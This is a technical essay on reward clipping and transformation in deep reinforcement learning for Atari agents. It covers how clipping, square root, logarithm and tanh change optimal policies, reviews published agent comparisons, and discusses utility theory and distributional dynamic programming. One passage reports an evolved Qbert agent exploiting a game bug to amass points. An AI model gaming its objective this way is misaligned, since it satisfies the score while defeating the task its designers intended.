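The Deep Q-Network was meant to learn many Atari games with a single set of learning parameters. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1600. Clipping rewards to the range [−1, 1] takes one line of code, makes both worth 1, and keeps every return between −100 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

Standard safeguards against large gradients do not adequately replace reward clipping. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained A2C on raw Atari rewards with adaptive step sizes and a cap on the gradient, and the agent still performed very poorly. Clipping also kept a significant overall advantage over Pop-Art. They suggest that clipping helps with more than scale, because collecting rewards as often as possible is a good strategy in many Atari games.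 Recent work such as *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards.

Dividing each game's rewards by a constant would preserve the optimal policy, but a developer would have to choose the constant for every game, often before knowing what rewards a skilled agent will find. If the constant is large enough to scale down rare large rewards, the common small ones barely affect learning. Clipping avoids this choice, but it changes the relative sizes of the rewards, so the optimal policy may change.

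## What does clipping or squashing each single reward do to the optimum?

Clipping is one of several changes that apply a function to each reward before the agent adds the rewards up. The common functions shrink large rewards more than small ones. This makes several small rewards worth more relative to one large reward, which can change the optimal policy.

### Sign, clip, square root, logarithm and tanh

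Researchers use the word "clipping" for two different functions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied the sign function, which replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The 2015 version of the agent, the Deep Q-Network, clipped rewards to the range [−1, 1], which leaves a reward of 0.2 unchanged.

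Other agents use smoother functions. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) replaces each reward r with sign(r)·log(1 + |r|). *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) lists tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, among the settings for its DreamerV2 agent. The signed square root, sign(r)·√|r|, compresses large rewards the least of the three. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) applies a variant of it to action values instead of rewards, which has different consequences.

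| Reward | Sign | Clip to [−1, 1] | Square root | log(1 + r) | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 6.32 | 3.71 | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 31.62 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

In exact arithmetic, tanh always maps a larger reward to a larger value. But tanh(10) is about 0.999999996, which 32-bit floating point rounds to 1, so rewards of 10 and 1000 both become 1.

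The sign function and clipping to [-1, 1] differ only for nonzero rewards smaller than 1 in size. Atari scores change in whole points, so the two functions agree there. They would differ for a robot that earned 0.2 for picking up a part and 1 for fitting it, because the sign function makes both rewards 1 and clipping leaves them unchanged.

Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames of the game, so it also matters whether rewards are clipped before or after they are added up. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library, adds up the rewards from the four frames and then, by default, takes the sign of the sum. Two rewards of 1 within the same action therefore count as 1, not 2. A gain of 5 and two losses of 1, each on a separate frame, count as +1, whereas taking the sign of each frame's reward before adding would give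 −1. The training objective therefore depends on the number of repeated frames. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* repeat each action for 16 frames, so more rewards can be combined before clipping.

### The two-route game

All five functions change the best choice from B to A, in both versions of the game:

| Function | Route A | Route B1 | Route B2 | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
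| None | 30 | 40 | 40 | B |
| Sign or clip | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | A |
| Square root | 9.49 | 6.32 | 2.83 | A |
| log(1 + r) | 7.19 | 3.71 | 1.06 | A |
| tanh | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | A |

The agent loses 10 points in each case because the functions compress one reward of 40 more than three rewards of 10. Chance plays no part, since nothing in B1 is random. For B1 to have the higher total under the square root, its final reward would have to exceed 90, because 3√10 = √90. Under the logarithm it would have to exceed 1330, because (1 + 10)³ = 1 + 1330, and under clipping no reward would be large enough.

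B2 does even worse because its single reward is larger, so compression shrinks it more, and the agent receives it only a fifth of the time. Under the square root, the reward at the lucky ending would have to exceed 2250, or 450 on average, for B2 to be the better route.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy by itself, but it can change the effect of a function applied afterward. Suppose we divide the rewards by 100 before clipping. B1 is then worth 0.4, still more than route A at 0.3. B2's lucky reward is now 2, which the clip cuts to 1, so B2 is worth only 0.2, less than A. The logarithm and tanh lead to the same choices because both are almost straight lines near zero. Dividing first doesn't change the choices under the sign function, which ignores size, or under the square root, where it shrinks all three totals by the same factor.

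Merging frames can also change the result. If each step of the game were a frame and each action lasted four frames, A's three rewards would add up to 30 before the sign function turned the sum into 1, so A would tie with B1.

A different kind of clipping acts on the errors in the learning update. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, the Deep Q-Network clipped these to [−1, 1] as well as the rewards. Clipping only the errors would leave B1 at its correct value of 40, because a certain reward keeps moving the estimate in the same direction until it is right. In B2, an estimate q between 0 and 1 moves up by an amount proportional to 1 in a fifth of the episodes, and down by an amount proportional to q in the rest. It settles where

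0.2 × 1 = 0.8 × q

which gives q = 0.25. The agent would therefore choose A over B2 even with raw rewards.

### Why only positive scaling is always safe

No function that compresses large rewards preserves the optimum in every task. This is true even when routes are deterministic and undiscounted and the function f is increasing with f(0) = 0. The condition f(0) = 0 excludes the separate problem of adding a constant to every step.

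Suppose n rewards of x have the same total as m rewards of y. The two routes tie, so they must still tie after the change:

n·f(x) = m·f(y)

A change that breaks a tie between two optimal routes leads to a wrong choice in another task. Suppose the change puts the first route ahead by d. We can build the other task by repeating both patterns of rewards K times and adding one extra reward of 1 to the second route. The second route is then better by 1 in the original rewards, but after the change the first is ahead by Kd − f(1), which is positive if K is large enough.

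Now set y = 1, so that x = m/n. The equation becomes

f(m/n) = (m/n)·f(1)

so f multiplies every positive fraction by the same number, k = f(1). Any other positive number lies between fractions that are as close to it as we like. Because f is increasing, its value there must lie between its values at those fractions, so f(x) = kx for every positive x.

The same argument shows that f is a straight line for losses too. A route that gains 1 and loses 1 has the same total as a route with no rewards, so f(1) + f(−1) = 0, and the slope for losses must equal the slope for gains. If a designer halved all losses and left gains alone, a route with rewards of +10 and −8 would be worth 6 instead of 2, and would wrongly beat a route worth 5.

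Functions that stretch large rewards can also change the optimal policy. In an example from *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3ʳ makes the first action worth 3 and the second worth 11/3, so the agent now prefers the gamble. Compressing functions have the opposite effect, making gambles look worse than they are.

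Skalse and colleagues show that multiplying rewards by a positive constant never changes how pieces of episodes rank by return. In some environments, no other change to the rewards of possible transitions preserves this ranking. In others, any strictly increasing change that keeps zero at zero does. They note that these increasing changes don't generally preserve the optimal policies, even though a person who ranked the pieces without error could not always tell the original rewards from the changed ones. The ranking shows which piece is better but not by how much, which an agent needs to know when outcomes depend on chance.

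### When clipping is harmless

In some games, clipping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If every non-zero reward is +m or −m, as in Pong, where each point is worth +1 or −1, each function in the table multiplies all rewards by f(m)/m. If each action is repeated for several frames, this also requires that no two rewards fall within the same action.

For games with rewards of several sizes, we can write the expected return as

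J(π) = the sum over all reward sizes x of x·Nₓ(π)

where Nₓ(π) is the expected number of rewards of size x that policy π collects, discounted if the return is. Applying f replaces x with f(x) but doesn't affect the counts. A policy that collects at least as many gains of every size as any other policy, and no more losses of any size, is therefore optimal both before and after the change. For example, if a game has coins worth 10 and gems worth 100, and a skilled agent has time to collect them all, clipping leaves the optimum alone. It matters when the agent has to give up gems to get more coins.

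In games without losses, we can instead count, for each size, the rewards that are at least that large. If a policy collects at least as many as every other policy at every size, no increasing function can make another policy better, because each step up in size increases the reward's transformed value. For example, three rewards of 100 beat three rewards of 10 under the square root, the logarithm and the original score. Neither route in the two-route game meets this condition, because A collects more rewards of at least 10 and B1 collects more of at least 40.

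Clipping turns every reward above 1 into 1, so it can make a worse policy tie with the best one even where it doesn't put the worse policy ahead. Pohlen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified game of bowling in which an episode is a single throw and the reward is the number of pins hit. A policy that always hits all ten pins is still optimal after clipping, but so is any policy that always hits at least one. An agent that learns to hit exactly one pin earns the highest possible training return but scores nine points below the maximum in evaluation. Taking the square root of the reward instead would keep ten pins as the only best result.

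If the outcome is uncertain, clipping can also make the worse throw strictly better. Suppose an ambitious throw hits all ten pins 80% of the time and otherwise misses them all, while a cautious throw always hits one pin. The ambitious throw scores 8 on average, but after clipping it averages 0.8 and the cautious throw averages 1. With the square root instead of clipping, the ambitious throw is still better, averaging about 2.5 compared with 1.

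### Maximising the number of rewards

Van Hasselt and colleagues describe clipping as optimising the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. Hessel and colleagues state that this is accurate if all non-zero rewards are larger than 1. If the game also has losses of at least 1, the agent maximises the number of gains minus the number of losses.

The clipped reward is often a good substitute for the score in Atari, but *Return-based Scaling* (2021) warns that clipping hides large rewards from the agent and makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

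*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* points out that in the game Private Eye, an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer an action worth 25,000 points to one worth 10. This mattered because the paper's method learns partly from human players, who do try to get the larger reward. The logarithm brings the agent's objective closer to theirs by making the two actions worth about 10.1 and 2.4. But five actions worth 10 points each have a transformed total of about 12, so the agent would still choose those 50 points over the 25,000.

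Clipping also removes the difference between small and large penalties. An agent would accept a loss of 100 to collect two rewards of 1, since the clipped total, −1 + 1 + 1, is positive. It may also give up a large gain to avoid small losses. In Pitfall, where rewards are rare and penalties are frequent, suppose a treasure is worth 2000 and reaching it involves five separate losses of 1. The trip adds 1995 to the score, but its clipped rewards sum to −4, so the agent does better by standing still.

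### Rewards that the agent can only partly observe

Clipping gives different rewards the same value, so Castro describes the rewards as partially observable. The clipped game is still a well-defined task with its own optimal policies, but the agent can no longer work out the original task from the rewards it receives.

For example, the best route in version B1 is B, but it would be A if the final reward on route B were 5 instead of 40. After clipping, both games give rewards of 1, 1, 1 on route A and a single 1 at the end of route B, so no learning algorithm that relies on these rewards can distinguish the two games, however long it trains.

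An Atari screen often displays the score, which could in principle reveal the difference that clipping removes. But Mnih and colleagues cropped the image to roughly the playing area, and the Q-learning update would use only the clipped reward anyway. The square root and the logarithm preserve this information, because anyone who knows the function can recover the original rewards from the transformed ones. But an agent that maximises the transformed total will still choose route A.

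## How did clipping change what Atari agents did and scored?

Clipping lowers the agent's score by 10 points in the two-route game, but nobody knows the optimal policy for most Atari games, so researchers compare trained agents instead. The usual method dates from 2013, when Mnih and colleagues trained agents on seven games with clipped rewards and evaluated them on the unmodified games. They warned that clipping "could affect the performance of our agent". According to van Hasselt and colleagues, nobody who improved on these agents over the next three years dealt with clipping or discussed its effects.

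### Fifty-seven games with and without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2016. They trained two versions of Double DQN on 57 games for 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. One version learned from clipped rewards, while the other learned from raw rewards and used Pop-Art to normalise the network's targets. They then took the best agent for each game and averaged its raw score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

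Raw scores differ enormously between games, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random agent's score) / (human's score − random agent's score)

Scores are scaled so that an agent that plays at random gets 0% and one that matches the human tester gets 100%. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games, including a tie at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The median difference was 0.4% and the mean was 34%, both in favour of the unclipped agent.

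A median so close to zero could mean that clipping hardly matters, but the raw scores for individual games show large effects in both directions:

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Centipede | 2091 | 12,017 | 5409 | 49,066 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6952 | 2711 | 4964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
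| Time Pilot | 3568 | 5229 | 8339 | 4870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |

Pong serves as a check. Clipping doesn't change its rewards, and the two agents have almost the same score.

The mean is much less reliable than the median. In Video Pinball, the human tester beat the random agent by only 1411 points, so the unclipped agent's shortfall of about 254,000 points counts as almost −18,000%. Recalculating from the raw scores gives a mean difference of about +60% without this game and below −250% with it. Setting the random score for Video Pinball to zero reproduces the published +34%, so that figure may result from a similar error. The recalculation confirms the median and the count of 32 games.

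The unclipped agent also learned without clipping its learning errors, and clipping those errors can by itself turn an agent away from a gamble, as it did in version B2 of the two-route game. The clipped agent's scores came from an earlier paper rather than from new runs alongside the unclipped agent. A small difference in a single game is therefore weak evidence about reward clipping.

Some of the unclipped agent's large losses probably have little to do with which rewards it preferred. It scored less than random play in Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. In Wizard of Wor it scored 483 points, compared with 564 for random play and 7492 for the clipped agent. In Chopper Command it scored 775, compared with 811 for random play and 5809 for the clipped agent. An agent that prefers large rewards should still beat random play, so the unclipped agents most likely failed to learn these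 three games.

### Ghosts, motherships and undiscovered treasure

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts briefly after swallowing a power pill. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1600, so the most valuable ghost is worth 64 pellets. Clipping reduces its value to that of a single pellet. The agent trained with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets. The agent trained with unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored 83% more, although it still fell short of the human tester.

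Time Pilot is an aerial shooting game in which destroying a mothership takes the player to the next level. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points at once. The clipped agent ignored it and shot at anything that moved. The unclipped agent seems to a human observer to understand the game better, but it scored 4870 points to the clipped agent's 8339, because steady, safer shooting earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99 that both agents used, which gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. The unclipped agent therefore took the large immediate reward at the expense of later points.

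Raw rewards make little difference if the agent never finds the large ones. In Private Eye, where a single action can earn 25,000 points, the clipped agent scored only 130 and the unclipped agent 287, compared with 69,571 for the human. In Pitfall, the unclipped agent did little better than the clipped one, scoring −2.6 compared with −29.9. *Return-based Scaling* lists Skiing as a game that clipping makes impossible to solve, but the clipped agent scored −9022, better than the unclipped agent's −13,585. Both did much worse than the human, who scored −4337.

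### Bowling

Bowling has become the standard example of the harm clipping can do, because a strike and a single pin give the same clipped reward. The scores that Pohlen and colleagues collected in 2018 seem to confirm it:

| Player | Rewards in training | Bowling score |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | – | 35.2 |
| Average human | – | 161 |
| Rainbow | Clipped | 30.0 |
| Ape-X DQN | Clipped | 17.6 |
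| DQfD | Logarithm | 97.0 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Raw | 216.3 |

Rainbow combines several improvements to the Deep Q-Network, and Ape-X DQN collects experience from hundreds of copies of the game at once. Both were among the strongest Atari agents of their time, but they did worse than random play in Bowling. DQfD is the agent from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, and Ape-X DQfD is Pohlen and colleagues' agent.

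Clipping may penalize good throws more in the full game than the single-throw example in the previous section suggests. A game has ten frames, and a player who doesn't knock down all ten pins with the first ball of a frame gets a second. If the pins from each ball arrive as a separate reward, knocking down one pin with each ball earns two clipped rewards per frame, while a strike earns only one. An agent that knocked down one pin with every ball would collect about 20 clipped rewards and score about 20 points. Rainbow and Ape-X DQN scored in this region, but it's impossible to tell from scores alone whether they played this way or just played badly.

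Ape-X DQfD differs from the two clipped agents in several other ways. It learned partly from five recorded games by an expert, whose best score was 149. Its discount factor was 0.999 instead of 0.99, so it gave much more weight to distant rewards. It also compressed its value estimates. Pohlen and colleagues removed some of their agent's components one at a time to measure their effects, but they used six other games and never tested a version with clipped rewards. The gap of nearly 200 points between Ape-X DQfD and the clipped agents therefore can't measure the effect of clipping.

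Two other results help to separate the causes. Double DQN's Bowling score rose from 68 with clipping to 102 without. Both versions used the same discount factor and no demonstrations, so this comparison is closer, though the clip on errors also changed. Hessel and colleagues trained an agent without demonstrations on undiscounted, unclipped rewards. It performed very poorly on most games but beat both Rainbow and Ape-X DQN at Bowling. An agent can therefore beat those two at Bowling without demonstrations, and both raw rewards and a longer horizon probably help.

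### Agents trained directly on the score

Some algorithms don't need to clip rewards. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy. In each round, the algorithm creates 798 variants of a neural network by adding random noise to its weights, and plays one episode with each. It then forms the next network from a weighted average of the best 50. Only the order of the episode scores matters, so huge rewards cause no more trouble than small ones. Because the algorithm ranks variants by the undiscounted score of a whole episode, its training objective is also much closer to the evaluation score than a typical Atari agent's is.

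The resulting agents focused on large rewards. In Space Invaders, the best one hit every mothership that crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, to collect points for destroying them as they arrived. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute this behavior to the lack of clipping, and note that the agents sometimes neglected the game's main objective to pursue large rewards.

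Their explanation is plausible, but they trained no clipped agents for comparison, and ranking by whole episodes could encourage the same behaviour. Pursuing large rewards also didn't always lead to high scores. In Space Invaders, their three runs averaged 2186, 1685 and 1648 points, below the clipped Double DQN agent's 2526. In Alien, they averaged between 4581 and 5879, above its 3748. The evaluation rules differed, so these comparisons are rough. Removing clipping from Double DQN made little difference in either game. Its score rose from 2526 to 2590 in Space Invaders and fell from 3748 to 3214 in Alien.

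Training an agent on the same score used to evaluate it also doesn't guarantee that it plays as the game's designers intended. In Qbert, one of the evolved agents completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in a way that triggered a bug. The platforms blinked, the next level never started, and the agent gained almost a million points before the time limit.

### A comparison that favoured clipping

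Hessel and colleagues ran the best-controlled test in 2019. They started with an A2C agent that used Pop-Art and learned its own discount factor and how many frames to repeat each action. They then replaced Pop-Art with reward clipping and changed nothing else. They trained both versions on 57 games, with eight random seeds per game, and the version with clipping had a significantly higher median human-normalised score.

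This seems to conflict with the result for Double DQN, but that result was close to a tie, with a median difference of +0.4%. Double DQN also learns action values from stored experience, while A2C trains a policy directly on its most recent experience, so the two may respond differently to rare large rewards. In the PPO experiments by Sullivan and colleagues, clipping also came out slightly ahead, which agrees with the A2C results.

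The two studies do agree about Centipede. Unclipped Double DQN scored nine times as much as the clipped version, and Hessel and colleagues also found much better scores with Pop-Art, while their clipped agents got stuck in poor policies. Because two different algorithms scored lower with clipping in the same game, an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

Hessel and colleagues also tested their adaptive agent on 28 simulated control tasks, where it clearly beat an agent with the usual Atari settings. The rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to the range from −1 to +1 leaves them unchanged. The advantage must have come from differences between the agents other than clipping, possibly including the normalisation.

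### How the wrong objective can lead to a higher score

The points an agent loses compared with the best possible score come from two sources. Let J be the evaluation score, J⋆ its highest possible value, π_train the best policy for the training objective, and π the policy that the agent actually learns. Then

J⋆ − J(π) = [J⋆ − J(π_train)] + [J(π_train) − J(π)]

The first bracket is the metric gap, and the second is the loss from imperfect learning. Clipping usually widens the metric gap, but it raises the score whenever it reduces the loss from imperfect learning by more than it widens the gap.

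Clipping can do this by making the training signal less noisy. Suppose every episode of a game contains ten guaranteed rewards of 25, and one episode in ten contains an extra reward of 1600. The raw return averages 410 with a standard deviation of 480, so it takes about 137 episodes to estimate the average with a standard error of 10%. The clipped return averages 10.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a single episode estimates the average with a standard error of about 3%. The clipped return is steadier because clipping removes most of what the large reward adds. If an agent can rarely reach that reward, ignoring it may lower its score only slightly, and the agent learns to collect the small rewards sooner.

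Clipping can also cancel part of another distortion. Time Pilot probably works like this, and a simple example shows how. An agent can take a reward of 2000 now and nothing afterwards, or collect 10 points per step for 300 steps. The second choice scores 3000, so it is better. With γ = 0.99, the two choices compare as follows:

| Objective | 2000 now | 10 per step for 300 steps | Choice | Score |
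|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, undiscounted | 2000 | 3000 | Steady rewards | 3000 |
| Raw, discounted | 2000 | 951 | One large reward | 2000 |
| Clipped, discounted | 1 | 95 | Steady rewards | 3000 |

Discounting undervalues the steady rewards, and clipping undervalues the single large one. With both, the agent makes the right choice. Removing only the clipping makes it choose wrongly and lowers its score by 1000 points. Bringing one part of a training objective closer to the score can therefore widen the metric gap if another part still differs from it.

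Clipping may also affect exploration and risk-taking. Hessel and colleagues suggest both as reasons for its advantage but didn't test them separately. Because clipping shrinks large rewards, an agent has less reason to risk a life for one, and staying alive gives it more time to score. This helps in games with many small, frequent rewards, which include much of the Atari collection. It helps much less in Bowling, where the number of throws is nearly fixed and the points depend on how good each throw is.

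Clipping is not necessarily a safe default outside Atari, because its success depends on the number of rewards being a good guide to the score.

### Current practice and current scores

Clipping is still normal in Atari research. It is the default in Stable-Baselines3, and in late 2025 Castro described it as part of how researchers turn Atari games into reinforcement learning tasks. Agents that avoid it mostly use smoother compression or normalised targets. Researchers report raw game scores for all of these agents, so a results table can compare agents with quite different training objectives without showing that the objectives differ.

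Atari scores have risen a great deal since 2013. In 2018, Pohlen and colleagues' larger agent had a median human-normalised score of 702% on 42 games and beat the average human in 40 of them. Castro notes that some agents now reach superhuman performance after less than two hours of play, and that many researchers consider the benchmark saturated. Newer work often aims for simpler methods or less computation rather than record scores. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* adds a bonus to PPO for actions that were common in the agent's best episodes. With one training run per game, it reached a median of 148.4% on 49 games and beat the human score in 32.

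High scores don't show that clipping has become harmless, because an agent can score well above 100% of the human score and still lose most of the available points to a poor training objective. The human score in these figures comes from a professional tester employed by the Deep Q-Network's developers, and in some games the tester was far from the best possible player. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tester scored about 7000 points, while the expert who recorded demonstrations for Pohlen and colleagues scored 55,021 in one episode. Their larger agent scored 20,873, about three times the tester's score but less than half of the expert's.

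Comparing whole agents is an even weaker way to measure the effect of clipping, because other design choices affect scores so much. In a ten-game test, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* found that replacing PPO's small image-processing network with a larger one raised the median score from 56.4% to 152.6%, without adding the paper's own bonus. An effect this large could easily hide the harm from clipping in a comparison between an old clipped agent and a new unclipped one.

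### What to log

A developer who trains on clipped rewards can detect a metric gap by recording at least two totals for every episode: the raw score and the return the agent is trained to maximise, calculated with the same clipping and discounting as in training. The code has to record the raw rewards before clipping them and sum them until the game ends, even if training treats losing a life as the end of an episode.

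If the clipped return rises while the raw score stays flat or falls, the agent is getting better at a task that no longer matches the score. If neither rises, the problem is more likely to be in the learning, and changing the clipping may not help. If both rise, training is going well so far, although a different objective might still lead to a higher score.

A stronger test is to train one agent on clipped rewards and another on raw rewards, then measure both on both scales. In the two-route game, the clipped agent takes route A, with a clipped return of 3 and a score of 30. The raw agent takes route B1, with a clipped return of 1 and a score of 40. Each agent does better than the other on the objective it was trained on, which shows that the two objectives favour different behaviour. If the clipped agent did better on both, as may have happened in Star Gunner, the raw agent would have learned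 badly. The score tables for Double DQN and Ape-X DQfD contain only raw scores, so readers can't apply this test to them.

It also helps to count how many rewards of each size the agent collects. In Ms. Pac-Man, these counts would show whether an agent had begun to hunt ghosts, even if its total score had barely changed. They would also show whether a game has rewards of different sizes. If it doesn't, as in Pong, clipping can't affect how the agent chooses between larger and smaller rewards.

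Any method that uses returns to choose its training data needs the same care. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* keeps the quarter of episodes with the highest undiscounted return and derives its bonus from the best of these. If a program calculates that return from clipped rewards, it will rank an episode on route A above one on route B, and the bonus will reinforce the worse route.

Castro recommends analysing each game separately and reporting confidence intervals and full distributions of returns, with less emphasis on a single average over all games. This matters for clipping because the median difference between the two Double DQN agents is only +0.4%, even though the differences include a ninefold gain in Centipede and a loss of more than four-fifths of the score in Video Pinball.

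## Can whole returns or value estimates be squashed without changing the optimum?

In the two-route game, taking the square root of each reward makes the agent choose route A over version B1, although nothing in B1 is random. We can avoid this by adding up the rewards before taking the square root, or by compressing only the value estimates that the learning algorithm stores. Both methods preserve the optimal policy when no outcome depends on chance. When outcomes do depend on chance, whether the optimal policy is preserved depends on whether the algorithm averages them before or after compressing.

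### Squashing the total

If every route has a fixed total G and f is strictly increasing, the route with the highest G also has the highest f(G). A policy that picks routes at random gets an average of f(G) over those routes, which can't exceed the highest f(G), so the optimal policies stay the same. f has to be strictly increasing because capping the total at 30, for example, would make A and B1 tie.

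The ranking of other policies can still change, as in the coin-toss example in the first section.

Chance can change the optimum too, as version B2 shows:

| Function of the total | Route A | Route B1 | Route B2 | Sure total worth as much as B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Square root | 5.48 | 6.32 | 2.83 | 8 |
| log(1 + G) | 3.43 | 3.71 | 1.06 | 1.9 |
| Square | 900 | 1600 | 8000 | 89 |

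With the square root or the logarithm, the agent correctly prefers B1 to A but wrongly prefers A to B2. The cause is Jensen's inequality, which holds for every concave function, meaning one whose graph flattens as it rises:

E[f(G)] ≤ f(E[G])

The two sides are equal if G is certain. For B2, the right-hand side is √40 ≈ 6.32, but the agent maximises the left-hand side, which is 2.83. The last column of the table gives the certainty equivalent, the sure total that the agent values as much as the gamble. Under the square root, the agent would give up B2, which averages 40 points, for any sure total above 8. Economists call this preference risk aversion.

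A convex function, such as the square, has the opposite effect. If the chance of the 200 points in B2 fell to 1/10, the route would be worth 20 points on average, and the agent should take A, which is worth 30. But the route's average square would be 4000, compared with 900 for A, so an agent maximizing the average square would gamble and earn 10 fewer points on average.

A concave function doesn't always change a choice that involves chance. If route A were worth 5 points instead of 30, the agent would still choose B2 under the square root. The policies that stay optimal under every increasing function are those that are at least as likely as every alternative to exceed each possible total. B2 isn't one of them, because A, at its original 30 points, is certain to exceed 20, while B2 does so only a fifth of the time.

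### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

We can ask which functions are safe for every possible gamble. A sure 40 points and a 1/5 chance of 200 have the same average, so an agent that maximises the expected score is indifferent between them. To keep it indifferent, f has to satisfy

f(40) = (1/5)f(200) + (4/5)f(0)

This puts f(40) on the straight line between f(0) and f(200). The same argument works for any three totals, because some gamble between the lowest and the highest has the middle one as its average. The whole graph of f must therefore be a straight line, and it must rise for more points to be better:

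f(G) = mG + c, with m > 0

This is the uniqueness part of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising the average of some utility function. Positive affine transformations of that function preserve all the choices, and no other transformations do.

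Adding c to the return is safe even in an episodic task, unlike adding a constant to each reward, because every episode receives c exactly once. Skalse and colleagues identify the reward changes that produce a positive affine change of the return. Apart from changes to rewards on transitions that never occur, these are positive scaling and potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state. The starting potentials must match because the theorem also covers comparisons between gambles over episodes that start in different states.

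The theorem also matters for learning a reward from human judgements. Someone who ranks finished episodes perfectly gives only their order, which any increasing function of the return would also produce. Skalse and colleagues prove that imperfect rankings can contain more information. In a common model of human error, a person picks the worse of two episodes more often when their returns are close, so with unlimited data, the frequency of mistakes gives the size of the gap. This works only if people make mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

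### Why the points already collected matter

If a designer wants a risk-averse agent that maximises the average square root of its total reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can't generally find the optimal policy, because the best action may depend on rewards the agent has already received.

Take a single choice between a sure 30 points and a 1/5 chance of 200. With no points so far, the agent should take the sure reward, as in the table. With 100 points already collected, the comparison becomes

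sure reward: √130 ≈ 11.40

gamble: (1/5)√300 + (4/5)√100 ≈ 11.46

The agent should now gamble. But if the state doesn't include the running total, a policy that depends only on the state has to make the same choice in both cases.

This is a problem for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task and finds the best action in each state from the values of the next states. Q-learning relies on the same recursion. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which objectives it can optimise exactly in undiscounted tasks with a fixed horizon. They prove that such an objective must have two properties:

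- **Independence:** if one distribution of returns is better than another, mixing both with a third in the same proportions doesn't reverse their order.
- **Translation:** adding the same number of points to both doesn't reverse their order either.

For continuous objectives, independence leads back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, so the objective has to be equivalent to the average of some function of the return. Translation rules out the square root, as the example with 100 points shows. Apart from the ordinary mean, the only continuous objectives left are equivalent to the exponential utility

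U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse, a positive λ makes it seek risk, and U approaches the mean as λ approaches zero. The exponential works because

exp(λ(c + G)) = exp(λc) · exp(λG)

so c points already collected multiply the exponential term for every option by the same factor. At λ = −0.01, the sure reward is worth 30 and the gamble about 19. With 100 points collected first, they are worth 130 and 119, so the agent makes the same choice.

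An objective that dynamic programming can optimise exactly can still have a different optimal policy from the score. At λ = −0.01, the agent takes A instead of B2 and loses 10 points on average. At λ = −0.001, B2 is worth about 36.9 and the agent chooses it. The agent's choice switches at about λ = −0.0036, so mild risk aversion is harmless in this game, but the limit would differ in another game.

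Marthe and colleagues' result also applies to distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. This doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that the recursion can optimise exactly. With discounting, even the exponential utility is no longer in that set. Rewards from step h on are then scaled by γʰ, so the agent has to replace λ with λγʰ, and its best action depends on the time as well as the state.

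### Adding the running total to the state

The natural remedy is to include the points collected so far in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this extra number the stock and update it by

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. When the state includes the stock, distributional dynamic programming can maximise the average of any function of the return in an undiscounted task with a finite horizon. With the square root, for example, the policy can now take the sure reward at 0 points and the gamble at 100.

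Discounting restricts the choice of function. Multiplying all returns by γ must not change the agent's preferences, and for this f has to satisfy

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some constant α. The square root does, with α = √γ, but log(1 + x) doesn't. In tasks that never end, Ávila Pires and colleagues also require a limit on the slope of f. The square root fails this condition because it is infinitely steep at zero.

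Optimization can fail when the function applied to the return has a jump. For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing, and its objective is the probability that its discounted return is above zero. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, as long as the agent eventually takes the reward. An algorithm that chooses each action by assuming it will act optimally afterwards may therefore wait every time and never collect the reward.

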